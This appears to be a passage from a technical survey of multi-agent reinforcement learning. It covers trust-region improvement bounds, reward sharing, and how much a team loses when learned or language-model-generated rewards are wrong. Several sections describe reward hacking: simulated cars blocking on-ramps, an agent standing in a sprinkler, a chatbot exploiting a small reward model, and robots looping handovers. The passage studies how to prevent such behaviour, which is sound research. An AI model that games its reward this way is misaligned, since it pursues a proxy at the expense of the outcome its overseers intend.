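The same bound applies to a team if the joint action is treated as one choice, but no single agent controls the joint action. Suppose two robots are at a narrow doorway, and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them enters and 0 otherwise. Each enters with probability 0.4, so the team earns 0.48 on average. If one robot keeps behaving this way, the team earns 0.6 on average when the other enters and 0.4 when it waits. The team's average therefore rises to 0.6 if only one robot switches to always entering, but falls to 0 if both do.

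One solution is to update the agents in turn. After the first robot switches, the second finds that waiting earns 1 and entering earns 0, so it waits. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes an existing method of this kind, HATRPO, whose bound sums one gain and one penalty per agent. Any agent can keep its old policy and contribute zero, so the total never has to be negative.

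The bound assumes that each agent knows its advantages after the earlier agents' updates. In practice, the algorithm estimates them by reweighting old data by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, multiplied over all agents that have already updated. These products can be very noisy, and Le and Ta measured variances of up to a million in a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents. They cap the product at 1, which keeps the variance bounded but adds a further penalty to the guarantee.

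*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in teams of language models that take turns writing into a shared conversation. If the models update one after another but all learn from conversations recorded before the first update, the penalty in the bound grows with the square of the number of models. If new conversations are recorded after each update, the penalty grows only in proportion to the number of models. A team of eight small models reached 87.9% accuracy on a mathematics test when trained on new conversations and 58.7% when trained on old ones.

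These results support collecting fresh data more than they support the numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, advantages of at most 1 and the experiments' divergence limit of 0.01, the theorem subtracts about 1,400 per model, but no update within that limit can have a true surrogate gain above about 14. Xie and colleagues describe the bound they track during training as a diagnostic, not a literal guarantee.

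### Can agents improve together without communicating?

Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, wanted all agents to update at once without exchanging any information. Every agent receives the team reward and estimates the advantages of its own actions, averaged over its teammates' old behaviour. Let Lᵢ be agent i's surrogate gain and Dᵢ the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies. For N agents, the theorem is

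V(π′) − V(π) ≥ Σᵢ [Lᵢ/N − M√Dᵢ − C·Dᵢ],

with M = 2A_max/(1 − γ) and C as before. The right-hand side has a separate term for each agent, which the agent can maximise on its own. The proof starts from the joint bound. The joint gain differs from Lᵢ only because agent i's teammates change too, and this difference is at most M times the square root of their summed divergences. Averaging over the N agents produces the factor 1/N.

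With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, M is 200 and C is 39,600. Suppose an agent raises the probability of an action from 50% to 50.7%, which is a KL divergence of 0.0001. The penalty for each agent that makes such a change is 200 × 0.01 + 39,600 × 0.0001 = 5.96.

No gain can outweigh this penalty. By the inequalities used in the proof, Lᵢ is at most M√Dᵢ, which is 2 in this example, and only 1/N of Lᵢ counts towards the bound. The same comparison holds for any change of policy, so the bound never rises above zero. An agent that maximises its exact term will therefore keep its old policy. The theorem is correct, and the team never gets worse, but only because no agent changes its policy.

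In the doorway example, if both robots raise their probability of entering from 0.40 to 0.45, the team's average rises from 0.48 to 0.495. Each robot's surrogate gain is 0.01, and the interaction between their changes lowers the team's average by 0.005. The theorem averages the two gains instead of adding them and subtracts a square-root penalty of about 0.15, so it guarantees only that the team loses no more than 0.14. This penalty shrinks in proportion to the change, as the gain does. The actual loss from the interaction depends on the product of the two changes, so it shrinks much faster. Bounds whose penalties contain only squares and products of changes, like the joint bound, can therefore certify that small updates improve the team's average.

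Practical algorithms avoid the large constants. Clipping, the most common approach, ignores any further gain from changing an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability differs from 1 by more than a limit, often 20%. This discourages large updates but doesn't check that the gain exceeds the penalty. Su and Lu instead replace M and C with two coefficients that double or halve to keep the average divergence near a target. For StarCraft battles the target was 0.02, and at that divergence the constants above would give each agent a penalty of about 820. Su and Lu acknowledge that the practical algorithm may lose the guarantee. It did better than independent agents trained with clipping in most tasks, including a simulated humanoid with 17 agents. These results are evidence that the tuned algorithm works, but they don't support the bound.

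### Sharing suggestions instead of rewards

In the methods above, every agent either receives the team reward or learns from an estimate of it. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) considers agents with private rewards. The team reward is the sum of these rewards, and no agent sees it. Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for every other agent. It chooses these policies to raise its own advantage, as though everyone would follow its suggestions, but a penalty applies when its suggestions differ from what the others do or when its own behaviour differs from what they suggest.

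The theorem again bounds the new value of the team from below:

V(π′) ≥ V(π) + S − C · ΣDᵢ − E − f.

S is the sum of the agents' surrogate gains, each calculated under that agent's suggestions. E grows with the squared differences between the suggested joint policies and the actual one. The last term, f, depends only on the old policy. For each agent, it is half the largest absolute advantage, times the number of possible joint actions, times the sum over states of the square of the discounted number of visits.

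Jin and colleagues leave f out of the optimisation because the agents cannot change it. That doesn't affect which update is best, but the surrogate gain, S, has to exceed f before the theorem guarantees any improvement. For example, if eight agents with two actions each visit 1,000 states equally often, with γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, then f is 10,240 and S can't exceed 800. The theorem can't guarantee improvement in a case like this, though it is still a sensible guide to what to penalise.

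During training, agents send each other their suggestions and their own action probabilities in the states they have visited. They keep their rewards, value estimates and network parameters private. This reveals less than sharing a whole policy, but Jin and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee and assume that agents report truthfully. The practical version uses clipping and tuned penalties, and needs N² policy networks for N agents.

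In one test, predators decide whether to approach their prey. With two predators, each receives −1 if both approach and −3 if neither does. If only one approaches, it receives −4 and the other receives 0. Each predator does better by staying away, whatever the other does, but the team's total is highest when both approach. Because each predator does better when the other approaches, each suggests that the other approach, and the penalty pushes both to do so. After training, both approached almost every time.

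Across four tasks with five training runs each, suggestion sharing was competitive with methods that share values or policy parameters, and sometimes beat a learner with a central estimate of the team's total return. It did much worse without the penalties for ignoring suggestions. The method relies on agents suggesting actions that are also good for the team. A suggestion shows which action the sender prefers, but the penalty for ignoring it doesn't depend on how much the sender would gain. If the suggested action raises the sender's return by 1 and lowers the receiver's by 5, following the suggestion lowers the total.

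### Whose rewards enter the update?

When agents can see each other's rewards, an algorithm must choose which ones to count in each agent's advantage. In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, Zhao and Li (2026) prove for a single joint decision that this choice determines whose return the agent's average update improves. If the advantage counts only the agent's own reward, the update improves the agent's own return. To improve the team's return, the advantage must count every reward that the agent's action affects. Including any other rewards only adds noise.

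In one game, 20 agents stand in a ring, and one action benefits the agent that takes it but harms the next two. When agents counted only their own rewards, the team return ended at −159. Counting their nearest neighbours' rewards as well was enough to raise it to +158. Even in the first case, each agent was improving the objective it had been given, so the negative return didn't come from a failure to learn.

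In another game, each pair of neighbours receives equal payoffs from their joint choice. When one agent changes its action, the team's total therefore changes by exactly twice as much as that agent's own reward, so the individual reward is factored. Counting more rewards brought no benefit in this game.

A test on a simulated grid of 196 traffic lights shows the opposite risk, of counting too much:

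| Rewards counted for each traffic light | Team return | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1,653 | 6.8 |
| Its own and those one junction away | 1,664 | 6.7 |
| Its own and those up to two junctions away | 1,664 | 6.5 |
| All 196 | 1,068 | 15.6 |

Counting all the rewards gives the correct objective, but noise from distant junctions prevented the lights from learning it. Training each light on its own reward worked nearly as well as training it on its neighbours' rewards, because a light's queue depends mostly on its own actions.

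An algorithm can also account for other agents by multiplying their probability ratios into an agent's update. Zhao and Li show that at the old policy this has the same average effect as reweighting the rewards in the advantage. But the products become much noisier as the new policies move away from the old ones. If each ratio has a variance of 0.01, the product of 196 independent ratios has a variance of about 6. In the traffic test, multiplying all 196 ratios reduced the return to about 1,071, even when the advantages counted only local rewards.

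### Where the improvements stop

Even with the right objective and a valid bound, steady improvement can end far below the best return the team could reach. If the two robots at the doorway keep raising their probability of entering by equal small amounts, the team's average return climbs from 0.48 to 0.5, where each enters half the time. Entering and waiting then earn the same on average, so neither robot gains by changing alone, although the team could earn 1. Updating in turn can break this tie, because once one robot enters slightly more often, the other does better by waiting.

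Raising a floor under the team's return one update at a time doesn't help in the climbing game, where two agents can get stuck choosing action B for a payoff of 7, although both choosing action A would yield 11. If each agent moves 10% of its probability from B to A, the average payoff falls to 0.38 because their choices often fail to match. Each agent would have to choose A about 95% of the time before the team did better than at the start. An algorithm that accepts only improvements therefore can't move the agents from B to A in small steps.

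Le and Ta prove that their method approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that halves when the number of updates quadruples. They call it an open question whether such methods can reach the best joint policy when agents act independently. In the climbing game, such methods fail to reach it from some starting points. Su and Lu's algorithm also stopped well short of the known optimum in a randomly generated game with six agents.

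Agents that can see their teammates' choices before acting can avoid getting stuck at B in the climbing game. If agent 2 copies agent 1, moving 10% of the probability from B to A raises the average payoff from 7 to 7.4, and every further shift raises it more. Le and Ta report that earlier work proved that agents that condition their actions on one another in this way converge to the best joint policy. However, such agents can no longer act separately.

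## How much can the team lose when the generated rewards are wrong?

Most of the guarantees so far require the generated rewards to meet an exact condition, such as never adding up to more than the team reward. Rewards from a learned network or a language model will usually break such a condition somewhere. If the largest error is small enough, the team still can't lose much. But designers can rarely measure the largest error, and the guarantee is much weaker when they know less about the error.

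### A bound from the largest error

Suppose that g, the sum of the agents' generated rewards at a step, is within κ of the team reward for every state and joint action. Under any joint policy, the discounted difference between g and the team reward is then at most κ at the first step, γκ at the second, and so on, so their values differ by at most κ/(1 − γ).

As before, V(π) is the team's value under joint policy π, and π* is the team's best joint policy. Let G(π) be the summed surrogate value and π′ the joint policy that is best for the generated rewards. Then

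V(π*) ≤ G(π*) + κ/(1 − γ) ≤ G(π′) + κ/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π′) + 2κ/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π′ maximises G. The team therefore loses at most 2κ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 appears because the error can make the best policy look worse and the chosen policy look better. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proves this bound, with an extra term for imperfect training, for a method that produces a policy for any reward supplied later.

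Suppose ten agents each have a generated reward that can be off by 0.01. Their errors can add up to κ = 0.1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the team's loss is 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20. If the team reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 100, so the team could lose up to a fifth of the range of possible values.

One task comes close to this limit. The team must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. It earns 0.19 per step in room A, or 0.019 per agent, and nothing in room B. Each agent's generated reward is 0.01 too low in room A and 0.01 too high in room B, so the generated rewards total 0.09 in room A and 0.10 in room B. The team therefore chooses room B and loses 0.19/0.01 = 19. Raising room A's true reward towards 0.20 brings the loss as close to 20 as we like.

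Correcting any one agent's reward would change the totals to 0.10 and 0.09, and the team would choose room A, so the mistake can't be attributed to any single agent's reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar point about training one language model on several rewards. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training while doing badly on the true one. The paper defines multi-reward hacking as a property of the combined reward, not of any individual reward.

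An error that is the same everywhere adds a constant to every reward, which does no harm in a task that never ends. The loss depends instead on how much the error varies. If g minus the team reward always lies between a and b, the same proof gives a maximum loss of (b − a)/(1 − γ). So if the generated rewards are never above the team reward and never more than 0.1 below it, the maximum loss in the example is 10 instead of 20.

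Errors don't add up in this way if the team takes an average. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) bounds the loss when a team misjudges its members' abilities. The members' influence weights add up to 1, so if each estimate is within ε of the true value, the weighted average is too, however many members there are. Just dividing the total reward by ten doesn't make the errors matter less, though, because it also divides the value at stake by ten.

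### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound depends on the largest error over all states and joint actions. Designers usually know only the average error on recorded data, which can be small even when the largest error is large. Suppose a learned reward is too high by 1 in one state, which makes up a thousandth of the data, and is correct everywhere else, so the average error is 0.001. If no error exceeded 0.001, the team could lose at most 0.2 with γ = 0.99. But if the agents can stay in the faulty state, they can collect a false reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of up to 100.

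Training on the learned reward makes this more likely, because agents learn to seek whatever that reward overvalues. Even a very small error can change their behaviour a lot. Touati and Ollivier point out that if one action earns 1 and another's reward changes from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the returns change by at most 2ε, but the best policy may visit completely different states. If the learned reward is badly wrong in those states, the loss is no longer small.

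*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how this can happen in a traffic simulation, where a few autonomous cars were trained among human drivers. The true goal was short commutes, but the cars' reward was the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data from ordinary driving would not have revealed the error in the reward.

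The problem can also appear when designers reuse a learned reward to train new policies from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied these failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that learned alongside it, which doesn't show how well the reward evaluates a different agent's behaviour.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point lowers true performance. It derives a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline, and bounds how much reward the agent loses by stopping.

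### Rewarding a step on the way to the goal

Designers often reward intermediate steps because the true reward comes too rarely to learn from. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that even a relatively small reward for intermediate steps can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states. In the common state the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where it earns −1 and can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The measure of success is the average reward per step in the long run. The best policy always tries to move on, and earns

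ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the agent reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and earns 9.8 per step.

Suppose the generated reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20 = 50 instead of −1. An agent that keeps moving receives an average generated reward of 10.3 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state receives 50. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. This happens with a generated reward of M/20 whenever ε is below 1/19. In the numerical example, any generated reward above about 9.9 in the intermediate state is enough.

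This is consistent with the bound on the largest error. The payment is small compared with the reward at the goal, but it makes the generated reward wrong by 51, more than five times the best average reward, in a state where the agent can stay forever.

The theorem covers a more general kind of mistake. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of being in each state under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a generated reward conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a constant and a positive scaling factor, it equals

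(1 − β)r + βV*.

For any fixed minimum degree of conflation β, however small, they prove that every policy that is best for the generated reward earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. The example satisfies both conditions. They are stricter than necessary, since a degree of conflation of about 0.011 is enough in the example.

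They also prove that a common way of learning rewards can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and prefer the step that leads to the better state. A standard learning method assumes they are judging only the immediate rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, this method learns V* instead of r.

The proof of severe misalignment applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar misalignment is likely in any environment where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, but can often visit states that lead to high rewards and earn much less than average themselves. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player had to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

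Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its bonuses cancel over time, whereas the agent can collect the payment in the example at every step.

### A floor for rewards that correlate with the truth

Requiring a generated reward to be nearly right everywhere is often unrealistic. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the generated reward, which they call a proxy, have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs visited by a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They weight each pair by how often the reference policy visits it, with later visits discounted. On pairs it never visits, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

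Let P be the improvement in the proxy over the reference policy, and T the improvement in the true reward. Both are discounted averages per step, so they equal the change in value times 1 − γ. Each is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference policy. The departure from the reference policy is

χ² = Σ (μ′ − μ)²/μ,

where μ and μ′ are the fractions of discounted visits that the reference policy and the new policy make to each state-action pair. The theorem is

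T ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

To prove the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise that mean by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Rearranging this bound gives the result.

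The new policy must not visit any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain the rewards there. It must also visit states similar to those the reference policy visits, and similar action probabilities do not ensure this. Small changes in an insulin controller's doses, for instance, can gradually move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in action probabilities can't give a comparable guarantee in general.

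Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a higher floor by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

The table compares the two floors for r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, where P can be at most 1.

| Proxy improvement P | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Floor from Liu and colleagues |
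|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

The newer floor is never lower than the older one, and both are above zero exactly when P > √((1 − r²)χ²). The newer theorem can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only where the older one already guarantees some improvement.

### When the floor stays at zero

For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which a better policy exists but no policy has a floor above zero. When the correlation r is 0.5, the task has one step and three possible outcomes. Two thirds of the time, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one, and the reference policy picks each half the time. In the remaining third, the agent's choice makes no difference.

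| Outcome | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad action | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| No useful choice | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing the good action raises the average true reward from 0 to 2/3 (0.82 standard deviations) and the average proxy from 0 to 1/3 (0.41 standard deviations). But the penalty √((1 − r²)χ²) is 0.71, so the floor is (0.41 − 0.71)/0.5 = −0.60. A smaller change shrinks the proxy improvement and the penalty by the same proportion, so the floor is highest, at zero, when the agent keeps the reference policy. An agent that maximises the floor therefore avoids reward hacking but misses a safe improvement.

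Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five tasks, including traffic control. In the second task, managing a simulated pandemic, the reward left out political costs. In the third, giving insulin, the reward favoured low spending over health. The fourth was watering tomatoes in a small grid, where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. In the fifth, they trained a chatbot on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger model's scores as the true reward. Each figure is the median true reward of five runs.

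| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | Not tested |

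Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every task. Penalising changes in visits prevented this and gained over 80% of the available improvement in traffic and insulin, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. However, the results in the table are for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose it this way.

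Liu and colleagues instead chose the correlation setting that gave the best worst-case return. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that policies from the earlier method sometimes still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. The neural network that the method uses to estimate χ² had been trained too little to detect these visits, and training it longer greatly reduced them.

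The penalty for departing from the reference policy can also suppress good behaviour, because a policy that achieves the real goal may have to depart as much as one that exploits the faulty reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy that exploited the faulty reward. In four small grid tasks with ten runs each, often no strength did. In one task, no strength worked in any run. In another, some strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured the departure and turned value estimates into policies.

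Their own method instead checks new experience before the agent learns from it. When an observed reward differs clearly from the prediction of the agent's reward model, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of rewards and values, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If each score is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than the one trained without it, because the errors in the two scores can add up. κ counts twice in the bound on the largest error for the same reason.

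In seven tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data without reward hacking, and it can't reject a cheat that its reward model already scores highly. Without the check, agents trained on a fixed reward model still matched training on the true reward in five tasks. But in one run of another task, which simulated a walking robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

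### What several agents add

These single-agent results also apply to a team if one learner chooses the joint policy and maximises the summed generated reward. If each agent maximises its own reward instead, the team can fail even when the sum is exactly right, as with the robots that block each other in a doorway.

A team with more agents can lose more, because the agents' errors add up. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for their greedy algorithm, which has to estimate the rewards of every agent after the first. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, each of these agents can lose up to 2ε at each of H + 1 points in time. With N agents, the team therefore loses at most 2(N − 1)(H + 1)ε from these errors.

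Independent errors tend to cancel. If each of ten agents has an error of +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the total error is typically about 0.03 in size, and all ten errors are positive in only one situation out of 1,024. But if the team can choose among 5,000 such situations, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one will give every agent too high a reward. A learner that maximises the total generated reward will favour that situation if the true rewards are similar. This case is idealised, and real errors may be correlated, which could make the total error larger or smaller.

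The penalty for leaving the reference policy can grow much faster than the errors. Suppose ten agents each choose once between two actions, independently and with equal probability under the reference policy. The definition of χ² then implies that 1 + χ² for the team is the product of 1 + χ² for each agent. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy that sums equal, independent contributions from the agents.

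| Change of policy | Proxy improvement P | Penalty | Floor under the true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent acting alone always picks the better action | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ten agents each pick it 65% of the time | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Ten agents each always pick it | 3.16 | 19.2 | −20.0 |

Small changes by all ten agents can still guarantee an improvement. If all ten switch completely, χ² rises to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, because the reference policy takes that exact joint action with probability 1/1,024. A correlation measured over the reference policy's behaviour provides little information about such a rare joint action.

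An agent can also encounter states missing from its reward model's training data because its teammates have changed their policies, even if its own policy stays the same. In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) analyse a related effect. They learn a team reward, split it into weighted parts, and update each agent using its own part. They give an exact formula for how this differs from updating every agent to increase the whole learned reward. When agents learn from complete returns, the difference comes from each agent's effect on its teammates' later rewards.

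For this case, Bui and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of learning is at most

(ε/2)(γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻¹),

on a scale that accounts for how strongly each adjustment changes the agents' behaviour. Each agent has learned values for states and for actions, and ε measures how much the mismatch between the two varies across states. A mismatch that is the same in every state causes no error. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the bound is about 31ε. However, the theorem compares the updates only with the learned team reward. If that reward is wrong, removing the error in the updates can make the agents better at pursuing the wrong goal.

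Two agents may also exploit errors together that neither could exploit alone. Suppose two robots earn 1 for the team by delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and a designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every handover because handovers usually help. With γ = 0.99, passing the parcel back and forth forever is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10 in generated reward but earns the team nothing, while delivering it immediately is worth only 1. The generated rewards therefore favour the loop, but none of these theorems proves that agents learning separately would learn it. The incentive gives a reason to expect that they would, provided both robots discover the loop during training.

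## What do experiments with learned and language-model rewards show?

Designers can rarely prove that a reward from a learned network or a language model meets the conditions of a theorem, so they rely on experiments. The results are easy to misread because agents can collect more generated reward while the team's own reward falls, and some published scores add the two rewards together.

### Measuring whether a generated reward tracks the team's

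The most direct test is to train agents on the generated reward and then measure the team's return in new episodes. This estimates the true value of the learned policies without assumptions about the reward. But every candidate reward requires a full training run, and a poor result gives little information about what went wrong.

The definition of a factored reward leads to a test that takes less work. The test considers every change of action that would raise an agent's own generated reward while the other agents' actions stay the same, and counts how many of these changes also raise the team reward. Suppose two cooks each either fetch ingredients or serve soup. The team earns 20 if one fetches and the other serves, and nothing otherwise. The designer gives each cook 1 for fetching and 3 for serving.

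| Cook 1 | Cook 2 | Team reward | Cook 1's reward | Cook 2's reward | Moves that raise the mover's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches | Fetches | 0 | 1 | 1 | Either cook starts serving, and the team's reward rises to 20 |
| Fetches | Serves | 20 | 1 | 3 | Cook 1 starts serving, and the team's reward falls to 0 |
| Serves | Fetches | 20 | 3 | 1 | Cook 2 starts serving, and the team's reward falls to 0 |
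| Serves | Serves | 0 | 3 | 3 | None |

Two of the four improving moves help the team, so the reward scores 50%. But when each cook follows its own reward, both always end up serving and the team earns nothing. An average over all joint actions can therefore look acceptable even if learning leads to the worst one.

Counting only improving moves also misses behaviour that helps the team but doesn't raise the agent's own reward. In the number-sharing task of Jha and colleagues, sending a number is never an improving move for an agent rewarded for its own list, so it can't lower the score, although the team can't succeed without it. A designer should therefore also check how many of the moves that help the team also raise the mover's reward. In the kitchen, two moves from the top row and two from the bottom row help the team, but only those from the top row raise the mover's reward.

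Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of a task. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and a program ranks the same pairs by their return under the reward. Let P be the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs tied only for the person. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

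(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the driving example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward agrees with the person in the other five of the six comparisons, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A car following this reward would still choose the risky drive over staying parked.

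Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. They also asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for a small single-agent task. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients.

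The coefficient can also compare a generated reward with the team reward, but the designer must choose whose generated reward to use. In the earlier example, two plans returned 10 and 9, and the model assigned the agents 5 and 5 under the first plan and 8 and 1 under the second. The coefficient is 1 for the summed rewards and −1 for agent 1's own reward. The coefficient also depends on which trajectories are in the sample. If trained agents discover a kind of behaviour that the sample lacks, a high coefficient does not show that the generated reward agrees with the team reward on that behaviour.

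### Turning a language model's rankings into rewards

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, used language models to judge each agent's progress. Their method, LCA, describes two successive states from one agent's point of view and asks the model whether that agent's action helped the team. In one task, the prompt told the model to assume that the teammate would act as well as possible, much as separately optimal values do. A network then learns a score σ for each state, so that the probability of ranking state a above state b is

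1 / (1 + e^−(σ(a) − σ(b))).

The agent's generated reward for a step is the new state's score minus the old one's.

Asking the same question several times makes the reward smaller where the model's answers are inconsistent. If three of four answers rank a above b, the best-fitting difference between them, based on that pair alone, is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the answers split evenly, the difference is zero. To test this, Lin and colleagues took rankings from a hand-written rule, made four copies and reversed some of the answers at random. When each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of the four answers is wrong for only 2.7% of pairs, and another 15% are tied. In a task with two switches, agents trained with these rankings reached the best possible return. Repetition doesn't help if a model makes the same mistake every time.

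Lin and colleagues tested LCA on three tasks, with three training runs per method. In the first task, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. In the second, one agent cleared rubble so that another could reach injured people. In the third, five pistons pushed a ball. The baselines were QMIX, a simpler related method called VDN that adds up the agents' value estimates, and MAPPO, in which the agents share a value network during training. These baselines trained on the team reward, and another version of MAPPO added hand-designed individual rewards in the first two tasks.

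With rankings from GPT-4o, LCA learned faster than the baselines and reached the best return in the first two tasks within about 250,000 and 210,000 steps. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of the ball, and rankings from two smaller Llama models worked better there. Rankings from the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, failed to produce a useful policy in the switch task but succeeded in the other two. These results mainly concern the speed of learning. Lin and colleagues report that QMIX and VDN learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, but the comparison had ended by then.

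Their graphs plot the team reward plus the hand-made individual rewards, so in the first two tasks the score isn't the team's return. The ball task had no hand-made individual rewards, so it gives the clearest evidence that the generated rewards helped the team.

The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover LCA, although the formula looks similar. One difference is that LCA leaves out the discount factor. Suppose an agent moves from a state with score 0 to one with score 10 and stays there forever, with γ = 0.99. Under potential-based shaping, the agent receives 9.9 and then loses 0.1 at every later step, for a discounted total of zero. Under LCA, it receives 10 and then nothing at later steps, for a total of 10.

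LCA also gives an agent zero reward for a step on which it stays still. If a teammate's movements alternately raise and lower the agent's score by 1, and the agent's own actions don't affect the score, the agent can earn a reward of 1 every two steps by acting when the score rises and staying still when it falls.

Lin and colleagues appear to train the agents on the generated reward alone. Following the theorem strictly might then have left the agents with nothing to learn, because a true shaping reward without the team reward gives every policy the same value.

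### Reward programs selected by team return

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write programs that calculate an additional reward for each agent. They trained a new team with each program and selected programs only by the team's return, excluding the additional rewards. The language model wrote four programs, received the results and some measurements of the agents' behaviour, and wrote four more.

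The test used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents have 200 steps to deliver soups and earn a reward of 20 for each one. The baseline teams trained on the game's default reward for deliveries.

| Kitchen layout | Return, default reward | Return, first round | Return, second round | Soups, default reward | Soups, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 | 7.40 | 9.40 |
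| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 | 11.55 | 19.05 |

One of the baseline figures for Coordination Ring must be wrong, since 0.15 soups would earn 3, not 13. The improvement there is very large either way.

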